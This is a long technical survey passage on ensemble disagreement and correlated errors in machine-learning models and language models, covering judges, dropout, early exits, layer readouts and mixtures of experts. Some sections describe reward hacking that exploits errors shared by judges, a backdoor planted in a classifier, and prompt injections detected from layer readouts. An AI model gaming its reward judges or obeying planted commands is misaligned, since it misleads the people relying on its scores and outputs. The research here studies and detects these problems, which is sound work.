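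The growing visible share also affects the choice between training several models and training one larger model. In the earlier example, a larger model that uses as much compute as the ensemble is the better choice only if its loss is below the pooled loss of 2.4. Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested had a higher loss than a single larger model using the same compute, but the gap shrank as the models grew. On specialised text such as chess games and mathematical proofs, where disagreement can be several times higher, some ensembles had the lower loss.

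### Different models, similar mistakes

Shared mistakes are unsurprising in models that differ only in their seed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from different developers also share mistakes by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

When two models on HELM, a public leaderboard, both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random wrong choices would have matched a third of the time, since each question had four options. The data covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions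 they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture, or were more accurate. In the HELM regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies match on about 60% of their joint errors, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Kim and colleagues found the same trend when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, taking human ratings as correct.

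Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using CAPA, their measure of agreement corrected for accuracy. They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend. The trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions.

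Errors in the answer keys could exaggerate the trend. Suppose the key is wrong for 1% of questions, and two models make independent errors. If each model is actually right 70% of the time, then among the questions where both are marked wrong, about 5% are ones where both were right and the key was wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, the figure is about 45%. The models give the same answer on all of those questions, so key errors could make accurate models look more alike than they are, but they can hardly explain why models of average accuracy match so often.

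Newer models share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions written by law students and the project's legal team and reviewed by legal specialists. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions were about a resolution whose text wasn't in the prompt, or a ruling too recent for the training data. More models of the same kind wouldn't supply that information, but giving the models the documents might.

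A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding the best model requires labelled questions, and without them voting is much better than picking a model at random. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help because the models fail together is therefore too strong.

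They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

Forecast errors need particular care because chance in the outcome affects every forecaster's error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The errors correlated at 0.77 on average across the three pairs of models, and at 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

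The correlation between the three models' errors doesn't by itself establish Spiro's conclusion that they are in effect a single oracle with some noise. Suppose two forecasters predict fair coin tosses, and each forecast differs from 0.5 by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their mistakes about the probability are unrelated, but their errors measured against the outcomes correlate at 0.96, because each toss adds the same 0.5 or −0.5 to both.

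All three models in Spiro's data overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of shared error. Luck in individual outcomes is unlikely to explain this, because it should mostly average out over 568 questions. Averaging the three forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

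Correlated errors limit how much an ensemble gains from extra members. If N errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

variance of the average error = (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

With independent errors, r is zero and the variance is σ²/N. The effective ensemble size is the number of independent members whose average would have the same variance as the correlated ensemble's:

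effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The effective number of independent members equals N, the actual number of members, if their errors are independent, and 1 if their errors are identical. As N grows, it approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between members' errors. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million members are equivalent to no more than two independent ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the correlation between models' errors on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They expressed errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate a hundred times too high has an error of 2.

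Across the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. Thirty such answers are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.10, independent answers. For answers from different models, the correlation between errors was 0.591, so 30 of them are equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers. By the same formula, adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 1.69.

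The same numbers give an estimate of how much of the error appears as disagreement. If the errors average zero and have equal variance, the expected variance among the members is σ² × (1 − r) × (N − 1)/N. With 30 answers from one model, this is about 9% of the average squared error. With 30 answers from different models, it is about 40%, and the other 60% remains as error in the average estimate. The share that disagreement misses is probably somewhat larger, because most of the models tended to overestimate overall and the formula leaves out shared bias.

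These correlations don't mean that one answer influenced another. A model asked repeatedly for a quantity whose true value is 1 million might answer 90 million, 100 million and 110 million. The answers vary independently around the model's usual estimate, but that estimate is a hundred times too high. Averaging more answers from the same model brings the average closer to 100 million.

For the median model, averaging 30 of its answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculate that the reduction would have been 74% to 79% if each model's answers had been centred on the truth. The models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this shared tendency explained only about 17% of their consistent errors. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause either, since removing the 5.5% of questions that the researchers flagged because their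 listed answers might be wrong changed the average error per question by only about 5%.

Combining models helped more. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of them. However, none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team made only of the most accurate model. The models ran without extended reasoning, so the results may differ with it.

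In an experiment on debate, teams of five copies of the same model answered separately, then revised their answers twice after seeing one another's. The typical spread of a team's answers fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude, but the typical size of the error they shared stayed at 2.64 orders of magnitude. Copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' improved by at least as much. Engineers who use disagreement as a warning should therefore measure it before the models see one another's answers.

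### When a system searches for answers that judges overrate

Many developers grade models with other models, using either a reward model, which is a network trained to score answers as people would, or a language-model judge, which is a general language model prompted to grade them. A judge is likely to mark a mistake as correct if it would have made the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

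Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when 9 judges graded 39 models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's written answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate when both models answered the same questions as multiple choice (51% compared with 41%). Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independent grades.

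The problem gets worse when a system optimises for the scores. In best-of-K selection, a model writes K candidate answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one candidate deserves a 7, and three judges give it 6, 7 and 8. Another deserves a 5 but is long, and all three judges overrate long answers, so each gives it an 8. The system picks the long answer. Subtracting points for disagreement would increase its lead, because the judges disagree only about the better answer.

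According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, first released in 2023, found that ensembles of reward models often reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped more when the differences between members were introduced before fine-tuning rather than only during it. But every member shared some failures, which optimisation could still exploit.

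Afrin and Shihab analyse this limit mathematically. In a simple case, each judge's score is the true quality plus an error shared by all judges and an independent error of its own. With J judges,

variance of the average score's error = shared variance + (own variance)/J

expected disagreement = (own variance) × (J − 1)/J

The formula for expected disagreement doesn't include the shared variance. If the shared and own variances are both 1, five judges have an expected disagreement of 0.8, and the error of their average score has a variance of 1.2. If the shared error disappeared, that error variance would fall to 0.2, but the expected disagreement would still be 0.8.

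Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, scores alone can't identify an error that all judges share. If five judges all give an answer an 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 and all five may overrate it by 3. Detecting a shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

They also limit how much damage a search can do. If large errors are no more common than a normal distribution with variance v would allow, the expected overestimate of the chosen answer is at most

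judges' average bias on that prompt + √(2v log K)

Here v is the variance of the error in the average score, assuming that error is normally distributed. A constant bias on a prompt shifts every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. The chosen candidate's expected quality falls below the best candidate's by at most twice the square-root term.

Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 doubles the square-root term. Adding judges reduces v, but never below the shared variance. If the shared variance and each judge's own variance are both 1, v is 2 with one judge and approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. The square-root term is then the same for one judge choosing among 10 candidates as for an unlimited number of judges choosing among 100. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 can therefore offset all the protection that more judges of the same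 kind could provide.

This is an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't predict how much a particular system will lose. It also assumes that errors stay within their limit as the search adapts. A model trained for a long time against the same judges may learn to produce answers with unusually large shared errors, and the upper limit on the loss would then no longer apply.

Measuring the shared error is also difficult, because noise in the outside measure of quality looks the same as an error shared by all the judges. Chance in the outcomes has the same effect on Spiro's forecasting errors. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures whose own errors are unrelated, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. The covariance between the judges' errors against one measure and their errors against the other then gives the judges' true error covariance. Two closely related language models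 would be poor measures for this purpose, because their errors are likely to be correlated.

### Errors that disagreement still catches

A defender of ensembles can reply that disagreement can be useful even if it misses some errors. If an answer exploits a weakness in only one of five judges and gets scores of 9, 5, 5, 5 and 5, the disagreement is easy to see. A system that ranks answers by their lowest score would ignore the 9.

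The Colombian law results also support this reply. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on only 5, so when all 15 gave the same answer, it was right at least 95% of the time. The best model was right on 90.5% of all the questions. Agreement among the 15 models was a much better sign of a right answer than the self-consistency of GPT-4.1 in Ding's experiments, where the majority answer was often wrong even when most of the samples agreed. However, disagreement among the models produced many false alarms. They split on at least 205 questions, and the majority vote was right on about 78% of those.

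Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether disagreement identifies the passages where language models have the most avoidable loss, which they estimated with a stronger reference model. For the largest models in each of four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in avoidable loss. The entropy of a single model's prediction explained less in every family, from 10% to 27%. For the character-level models, entropy did better than disagreement at every size.

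Disagreement has an advantage in this test partly because the average member's avoidable loss includes the disagreement itself. The result therefore doesn't show how well disagreement identifies the loss that remains after pooling.

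## Disagreement among the parts of one network

A deep ensemble multiplies the compute and storage needed for one network by the number of members. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) cites this as a reason to look for lighter alternatives that get several answers from one network. An engineer can switch off parts of the network at random, attach extra outputs, read a prediction from earlier layers, or compare the subnetworks that process an input. The resulting submodels share weights and training data, so they are likely to share errors.

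### Random dropout masks

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero for each example, so that the network can't depend heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on and proceed as follows:

1. Choose at random which units to drop. This choice is called a mask.
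2. Run the input through the remaining units and record the output.
3. Repeat with new masks, for T runs in total.
4. Use the average output as the prediction and the variance of the outputs as the measure of disagreement.

If the network predicts a quantity, the method also adds a constant to the variance to account for noise in the outcome. It works without retraining on any network that already uses dropout, and ten runs gave a reasonable estimate.

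Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 in steps to make 12 images and ran each through a digit classifier 100 times. The classifier labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On an image near the middle, the scores for the leading digits varied so much between runs that their ranges overlapped. One run could therefore score 5 far above the other digits while the next scored another digit highest.

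Disagreement between masks depends on how the network spreads an answer over its units. Suppose a score of 4 comes from a single unit, and each mask drops each unit independently with probability one half. Doubling the contributions that survive keeps the average score at 4, but individual runs give 0 or 8, a variance of 16. If four units contribute 1 each, the average is the same but the variance is 4. Neither variance directly shows what a network trained from another seed would answer.

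Gal and Ghahramani justify the method by proving that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The uncertainty then depends on which process the network approximates. They trained networks with two common types of unit, ReLU and tanh, on the same carbon dioxide measurements and used them to predict beyond the training data. The spread of predictions kept growing with distance for the ReLU networks but stayed bounded for the tanh networks, a difference due to the choice of unit.

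### Several heads on a shared trunk

A multi-head network has one trunk, which turns the input into a list of features, and several heads, each of which turns those features into an answer. The trunk runs only once per input, so extra heads need little computation. The heads start from different random weights, so their answers can differ.

The heads can't recover anything the trunk leaves out. If the trunk gives a shoe and a handwritten 4 the same features, every head will treat the shoe exactly as it treats the 4. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of methods, notes that heads sharing a trunk can differ only in how they map features to answers. It says that how strongly shared training makes the heads converge is an open question.

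If the trunk is frozen and each head is a single layer trained on log loss with a penalty for large weights, the heads have exactly one best setting of their weights. With enough training, every head reaches that setting and the disagreement disappears, as in Young's collapse theorem. Engineers can counter this by adding a loss term that pushes the heads apart or by weighting the training loss differently for each head.

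### Disagreement that cancels out

Training can give each submodel its own loss or apply a single loss to their averaged answer:

separate objective = average of the submodels' losses

joint objective = loss of the averaged answer

Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared the two objectives in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, using whole networks as members. Joint training did worse for all eight architectures they tried, although the joint objective seems preferable because users will rely on the averaged answer. On ImageNet, five networks reached a combined accuracy of 68.1% when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly.

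The two objectives differ by exactly the disagreement term in the ambiguity decomposition, so joint training rewards disagreement. When the earlier forecasts moved from 18 and 24 degrees to 15 and 27, both got worse and their variance rose. Their mean stayed at 21, so the joint objective would be the same for both pairs. Two heads can increase their disagreement in this way on every input by adding constant offsets that cancel, here −3 and +3 degrees, without learning anything new about the weather.

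Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. It requires no coordination, because the joint objective doesn't penalise offsets that cancel. To look for it, they trained ensembles on four tabular datasets and subtracted each member's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged. In jointly trained ensembles, this typically removed about half the disagreement. Some of the rest could also come from offsets that cancel but vary between inputs.

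Jointly trained members also depended on one another. Removing a few at random greatly increased the ensemble's error, because the remaining members' offsets no longer cancelled. Removing members from separately trained ensembles increased error only a little. The joint ensembles had a larger gap between training and test loss.

Submodels trained together therefore provide little independent evidence. Two heads may agree because they receive the same features, and heads trained on a joint loss may disagree because of offsets unrelated to the input (learner collusion). Giving each head its own loss prevents these offsets, but the heads may still agree because they share features. When Jeffares and colleagues mixed the joint and individual objectives, collusion typically appeared only when training was almost fully joint.

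### Early exits

An early-exit network has classifiers attached to intermediate layers, so an easy input can get its answer before the last layer runs. Engineers usually train all the exits at once, and *SQUAD* (2026) gives the standard loss:

total loss = loss of the final answer + Σ βᵢ × loss of exit i

The weight βᵢ sets the importance of exit i. Each exit has its own loss, so the exits aren't jointly trained in the sense of Jeffares and colleagues, but training one exit still changes the layers that later exits use.

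In the main case study of *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) avoided this by freezing a trained network and training only the exits. The network, VGG-16, classified small photographs into 200 classes. They attached six exits, after about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's computation, which gave seven answers per photograph, including the final one.

The final answer was right for 59% of the photographs, but at least one of the seven exits was right for 75%. So for about two fifths of the photographs the network got wrong, an earlier exit had given the right answer. Six random guesses would include the right class only 3% of the time, so chance explains little of this. The highest share for any network and dataset was half. Chance could explain more of the share on CIFAR-10, where six random guesses among ten classes would include the right one 47% of the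 time.

Nobody could achieve the 75% accuracy in practice, because users don't know which of the seven answers to believe. Kaya and colleagues therefore tested whether disagreement between the exits and the final answer predicts errors. Their confusion score adds up the absolute differences between the final probabilities and those of each exit. If the final probabilities for two classes are 0.7 and 0.3 and an exit's are 0.2 and 0.8, that exit adds 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to the score. They then rescaled the scores using the mean and standard deviation of the scores on the training images.

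The rescaled score averaged −0.29 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones. Only 5.5% of the wrong answers had a lower confusion score than the average right answer, while 24% had higher confidence than the average right answer. The confusion score therefore seems to miss fewer errors than confidence does. However, the comparison doesn't include how many right answers each cutoff would flag. An AUROC for both scores would have shown which is better.

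Exits can also reveal tampering. Kaya and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network whose trainer had planted a backdoor, so that a small white square in the corner of almost any image made the network classify it as a dog. On images with the square, the fourth exit was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final output 12%. In this case, the drop in accuracy from exit to exit showed where in the network the backdoor took effect.

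### Reading a prediction from a language model's layers

Most language models have no early exits, but their structure allows a rough substitute. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and adds an update to it. After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state (rescales its numbers to a standard range) and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score per token. The logit lens applies the same final step after an earlier layer:

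probabilities at layer l = softmax(W × norm(hₗ))

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, W is the output matrix, and softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. In the invented example below, a 24-layer model continues the text "The capital of Australia is", and only three tokens are possible.

| Read after layer | Scores for Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne | Probabilities |
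|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 |
| 16 | 2.0, 2.0, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |
| 24 (final) | 1.5, 4.0, 0.0 | 0.07, 0.91, 0.02 |

A late change like this could mean that the later layers supplied a fact the earlier ones lacked, but later layers can also make an answer worse. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, gave three models prompts that contained wrongly answered examples. Readouts from an early layer were the most accurate, and by the final layer accuracy had fallen to chance.

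The change may also have nothing to do with uncertainty, because training never required the layer-8 hidden state to work with the output matrix. Suppose the later layers add 3 to the score for "Canberra" on every input. A readout at layer 8 leaves out that constant, so its score for "Canberra" is always too low, and the later shift towards "Canberra" is not evidence that the model was unsure about Australia's capital.

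Belrose and colleagues found large distortions of this kind. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average prediction differed from the final layer's by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the most recent input token.

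Their alternative, the tuned lens, first translates each hidden state into the form that the final step expects:

probabilities at layer l = softmax(W × norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Each layer has its own learned matrix Aₗ and constants bₗ, while the model stays frozen. This greatly reduces the distortion. But training fits the translation to the model's final output, not to the right answers, so a tuned readout is best understood as a forecast of that output from a partly processed input. If the readout differs from the final answer, this shows only that the early layer didn't yet contain enough information, in a form the translation can use, to predict the model's output, not that the layer encoded a different answer.

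### Unusual paths through the layers

The sequence of readouts can still be informative as a whole. Belrose and colleagues tested whether it can be used to detect prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the input to make a model ignore its instructions. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a planted command to print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log probability of each option at every layer, then fitted an outlier detector to the sequences from normal prompts only.

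The table gives the AUROC for telling injected prompts from normal ones on five of the tasks, using one of the two detectors tested. The last column is for a simpler baseline, which measures how far the hidden state at one middle layer lies from its usual values.

| Task | Tuned-lens path | Logit-lens path | One middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
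| SST-2 (tone of film reviews) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MC-TACO (questions about time) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens detected the injections almost perfectly on five of the nine tasks, but the baseline did too, and the tuned lens clearly beat it only on ARC-Challenge. Comparing layers was therefore mostly unnecessary. The prediction paths also include the late layers, where the injected command had already changed the answer, so even a perfect AUROC doesn't prove that disagreement between layers revealed the injection.

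Belrose and colleagues also measured prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. The model tended to learn questions with greater prediction depth later in training, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across the 11 tasks they report. A late change is thus a moderate sign on most tasks that a question is difficult, but it does not necessarily mean that the answer is wrong.

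To detect wrong answers directly, *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) treats the layers as an ensemble whose members get stronger with depth, and uses the logit lens to compute an uncertainty score at each one. The scores for right and wrong answers differed most clearly at the final layer, though a similar pattern appeared several layers earlier. Detecting errors at an earlier layer could save computation, but the result gives no reason to prefer the earlier scores once the final one is available.

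Other methods compare the hidden states themselves. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) measures the cosine distance between the states of middle layers, on the hypothesis that unstable states go with made-up answers. This distance is 0 when two states point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on the variance of hidden states across layers, tracked from token to token. These measures may predict errors, but they don't measure disagreement between answers. Belrose and colleagues found that the form of the hidden states drifts steadily with depth, so the states of two layers can be far apart even when tuned readouts would give the same prediction.

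### Experts inside a layer

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers' components with many small subnetworks, called experts. For each token, a router gives every expert a weight and selects the few with the highest weights. The layer adds up their outputs:

new hidden state = old hidden state + Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ

Here gᵢ is the router's weight for expert i, Eᵢ is that expert's output, and the sum runs over the selected experts.

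Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, treat differences between the selected experts as similar to disagreement in an ensemble. They measure

expert similarity = Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ × gⱼ × cos(Eᵢ, Eⱼ)

where both sums run over the selected experts and low values count as disagreement. Suppose two experts have outputs at right angles. With weights of 0.5 each, the similarity is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, although the outputs are just as different. The measure therefore combines how much the experts differ with how evenly the router divides the work.

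Fonseca and colleagues combine expert disagreement with five other measures of routing and expert behaviour, and two that work in any language model. They train a small classifier on these measures to detect false claims, using labels from a language-model judge. Across five datasets and two models, its highest AUROC was 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for single tokens. The method doesn't require generating extra answers. Because these results are for all the measures combined, they don't show how much expert disagreement contributes.

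Experts that differ also may not be in conflict, because each expert's output in a layer is added to the hidden state, and a sum can require very different parts. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) studies models made by merging others, in which the router often selects different experts than it did in the original model. For 727 such changes, it compares the combined outputs of the old and new selections on the same hidden state. Their average cosine similarity was 0.896 to 0.976 across six settings, although the most similar pair of a dropped expert and its possible replacement averaged only 0.041 to 0.096.

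The two selections share some experts, which explains much of the match but not all of it. Random selections with the same overlap and weights were less similar to the new selection, by 0.112 to 0.147 on average. The experiment compares experts that replace one another rather than experts that work side by side, but it shows that nearly unrelated expert outputs can contribute to nearly identical totals.

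*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) treats disagreement among the selected experts as epistemic uncertainty, and similar router scores for several experts as aleatoric uncertainty. It uses more experts when the first ones disagree. Using more computation on tokens where experts disagree may help whatever the cause, but the two labels need separate evidence, since experts may differ simply because they do different jobs.

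A mixture of experts resembles an ensemble much more closely when each expert is a whole network. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) combines separately pretrained networks that each label every part of an image, and uses another network to weight their outputs for each input. Each expert makes its own prediction, so researchers can compute mutual information or variance as for any ensemble. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that the resulting scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated.

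### Cost and quality compared with separate networks

The methods save different resources. Dropout needs only one trained network but several runs per answer, though these can be done in parallel. Kaya and colleagues added exits to VGG-16 in about a tenth of its original training time. The exits hardly increased the computation per image, but they raised the number of weights from 21.2 to 26.8 million, and from 3.4 to 11.2 million in MobileNet, a smaller network. Training a full set of tuned lenses takes under an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

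BatchEnsemble saves memory and running time. All its members share one weight matrix, and each multiplies the rows and columns by its own learned factors. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, four separate members need about 2.36 million weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need about 596,000, only 1% more than a single network. Like LoRA members, BatchEnsemble members differ only by a small correction to shared weights.

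*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchEnsemble, dropout and deep ensembles, all using ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It also tested the networks on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. Disagreement is the mutual-information measure, and AUROC measures how well each method distinguishes house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

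| Method | Calibration error, familiar images | Calibration error, corrupted images | Disagreement, familiar images | Disagreement, house numbers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | – | – | 0.893 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.924 |

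Dropout achieved about half of the deep ensemble's improvement in calibration on familiar images and about 60% on corrupted ones, which is a good result for one training run. Every method was still badly calibrated on corrupted images. Dropout didn't help to distinguish the house numbers from familiar images, even though its masks disagreed more than five times as much on the house numbers. The deep ensemble did help, but a single network already had most of that ability.

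BatchEnsemble performed almost exactly like a single network. To find out why, Zamyatin and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with four members each. The BatchEnsemble members had nearly parallel weights and almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images. Separately trained members had less closely aligned weights and disagreed more often. The study that introduced BatchEnsemble reported better results with larger networks and much longer training, but it didn't measure disagreement, so the gains may have come from the extra capacity rather than from differences among the members.

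## Tracing disagreement to input features and learned cues

Suppose two input features are always equal in training, either both 1 or both −1, and the correct output is their shared value. Member A learns to copy the first feature and member B learns to copy the second, so they agree on all the training data. On the input (1, −1), A outputs 1 and B outputs −1. This disagreement shows that the training data did not determine which cue a member would learn.

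If every seed produces a member that uses the first feature, all the members output 1 for (1, −1), even though the data still don't determine which feature to use. Agreement therefore doesn't show that the data determined that choice.

Members can also use a mixture of cues. In a linear model, any two weights that add up to 1 fit this training data. The output for (1, −1) is the difference between the weights. Training leaves this difference at its random initial value, as in Young's linear example. If the initial weights are tiny, every member uses both features about equally and outputs roughly 0.

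D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform about equally well on new data from the training distribution. Changing the random seed is a conservative test for underspecification because it produces only some of those models.

### Language models that learned different shortcuts

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

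On the standard test, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. That assumption often holds in the training data but fails on the sentence pairs below, where the second sentence never follows from the first.

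| Type of sentence | Example | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | The cook called the guard / The guard called the cook | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The cook behind the guard saw the twins / The twins saw the guard | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The twins called the cook who the guard saw / The cook called the guard | 9% | 33% | 67% |
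| Conjunction | The twins saw the cook and the guard / The cook saw the guard | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The cook was helped by the guard / The cook helped the guard | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The runs seem to have relied on word overlap to different degrees. Some may also have been more reluctant than others to answer "entails" in general, but that explains little of the variation in their scores, because every run was right on at least 93% of the pairs where the shortcut gives the correct answer. Even the best run was right on only 55% of the pairs in the table overall, so none of them mastered the grammar.

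On the passive sentences, every seed led to the same cue. All 100 runs got at least 96% of these sentences wrong, so the runs hardly disagreed. Someone using disagreement to look for shortcuts would have found the problem with swapped subjects but missed the more serious problem with passives.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues, which suggests that the runs reached distinct solutions. They divided the 100 networks by accuracy on these sentences and found that the networks that relied on word overlap and those that used grammar lay in separate basins, which are low-loss regions of weight settings with higher loss between them.

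### Finding the cue behind a disagreement

McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would produce even more variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Results on the same test for shortcuts depended on both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

They also tried to identify a cue that the models disagreed about. All 100 models were about equally good at rating how similar two sentences are, and their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. They then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. This preference correlated with the real share of women in each profession at 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others.

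D'Amour and colleagues took 20 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained version and subtracted the group's average rating of each sentence pair from each model's own rating. They then used principal component analysis to find the pattern that accounted for the most remaining variation. This pattern accounted for 22% of it and, at its extremes, matched gender stereotypes. Models at one end treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "carpenter", as close to contradictory, while models at the other end did not.

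This method traces disagreement directly to a learned cue, but the choice of sentences made the cue easier to identify. They all paired a man or a woman with a profession, so gender was an obvious candidate. On ordinary text, researchers would still find a pattern of disagreement but would have to guess what it represents. In addition, 78% of the variation lay outside the gender pattern.

High disagreement doesn't always mean that models rely on different cues. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on ObjectNet, which has photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on 50.9% of these photographs, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same classes. But the classifiers were wrong on about 74% of the ObjectNet photographs, so much of the disagreement could be between different wrong guesses.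 Their accuracies were also nearly equal (standard deviation 0.2 percentage points). A statistical test suggested that some were consistently better than others, but this is much weaker evidence of different cues than the BERT results.

### Training members to disagree

If one cue is much easier to learn than the others, changing the seed may never reveal the alternatives. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of chest X-rays from patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show a thin drain inserted as treatment. A classifier can learn to look for the drain, and then fail on patients who haven't been treated. Lee and colleagues argue that ordinary ensembles don't solve this, because every member tends to learn the simplest cue.

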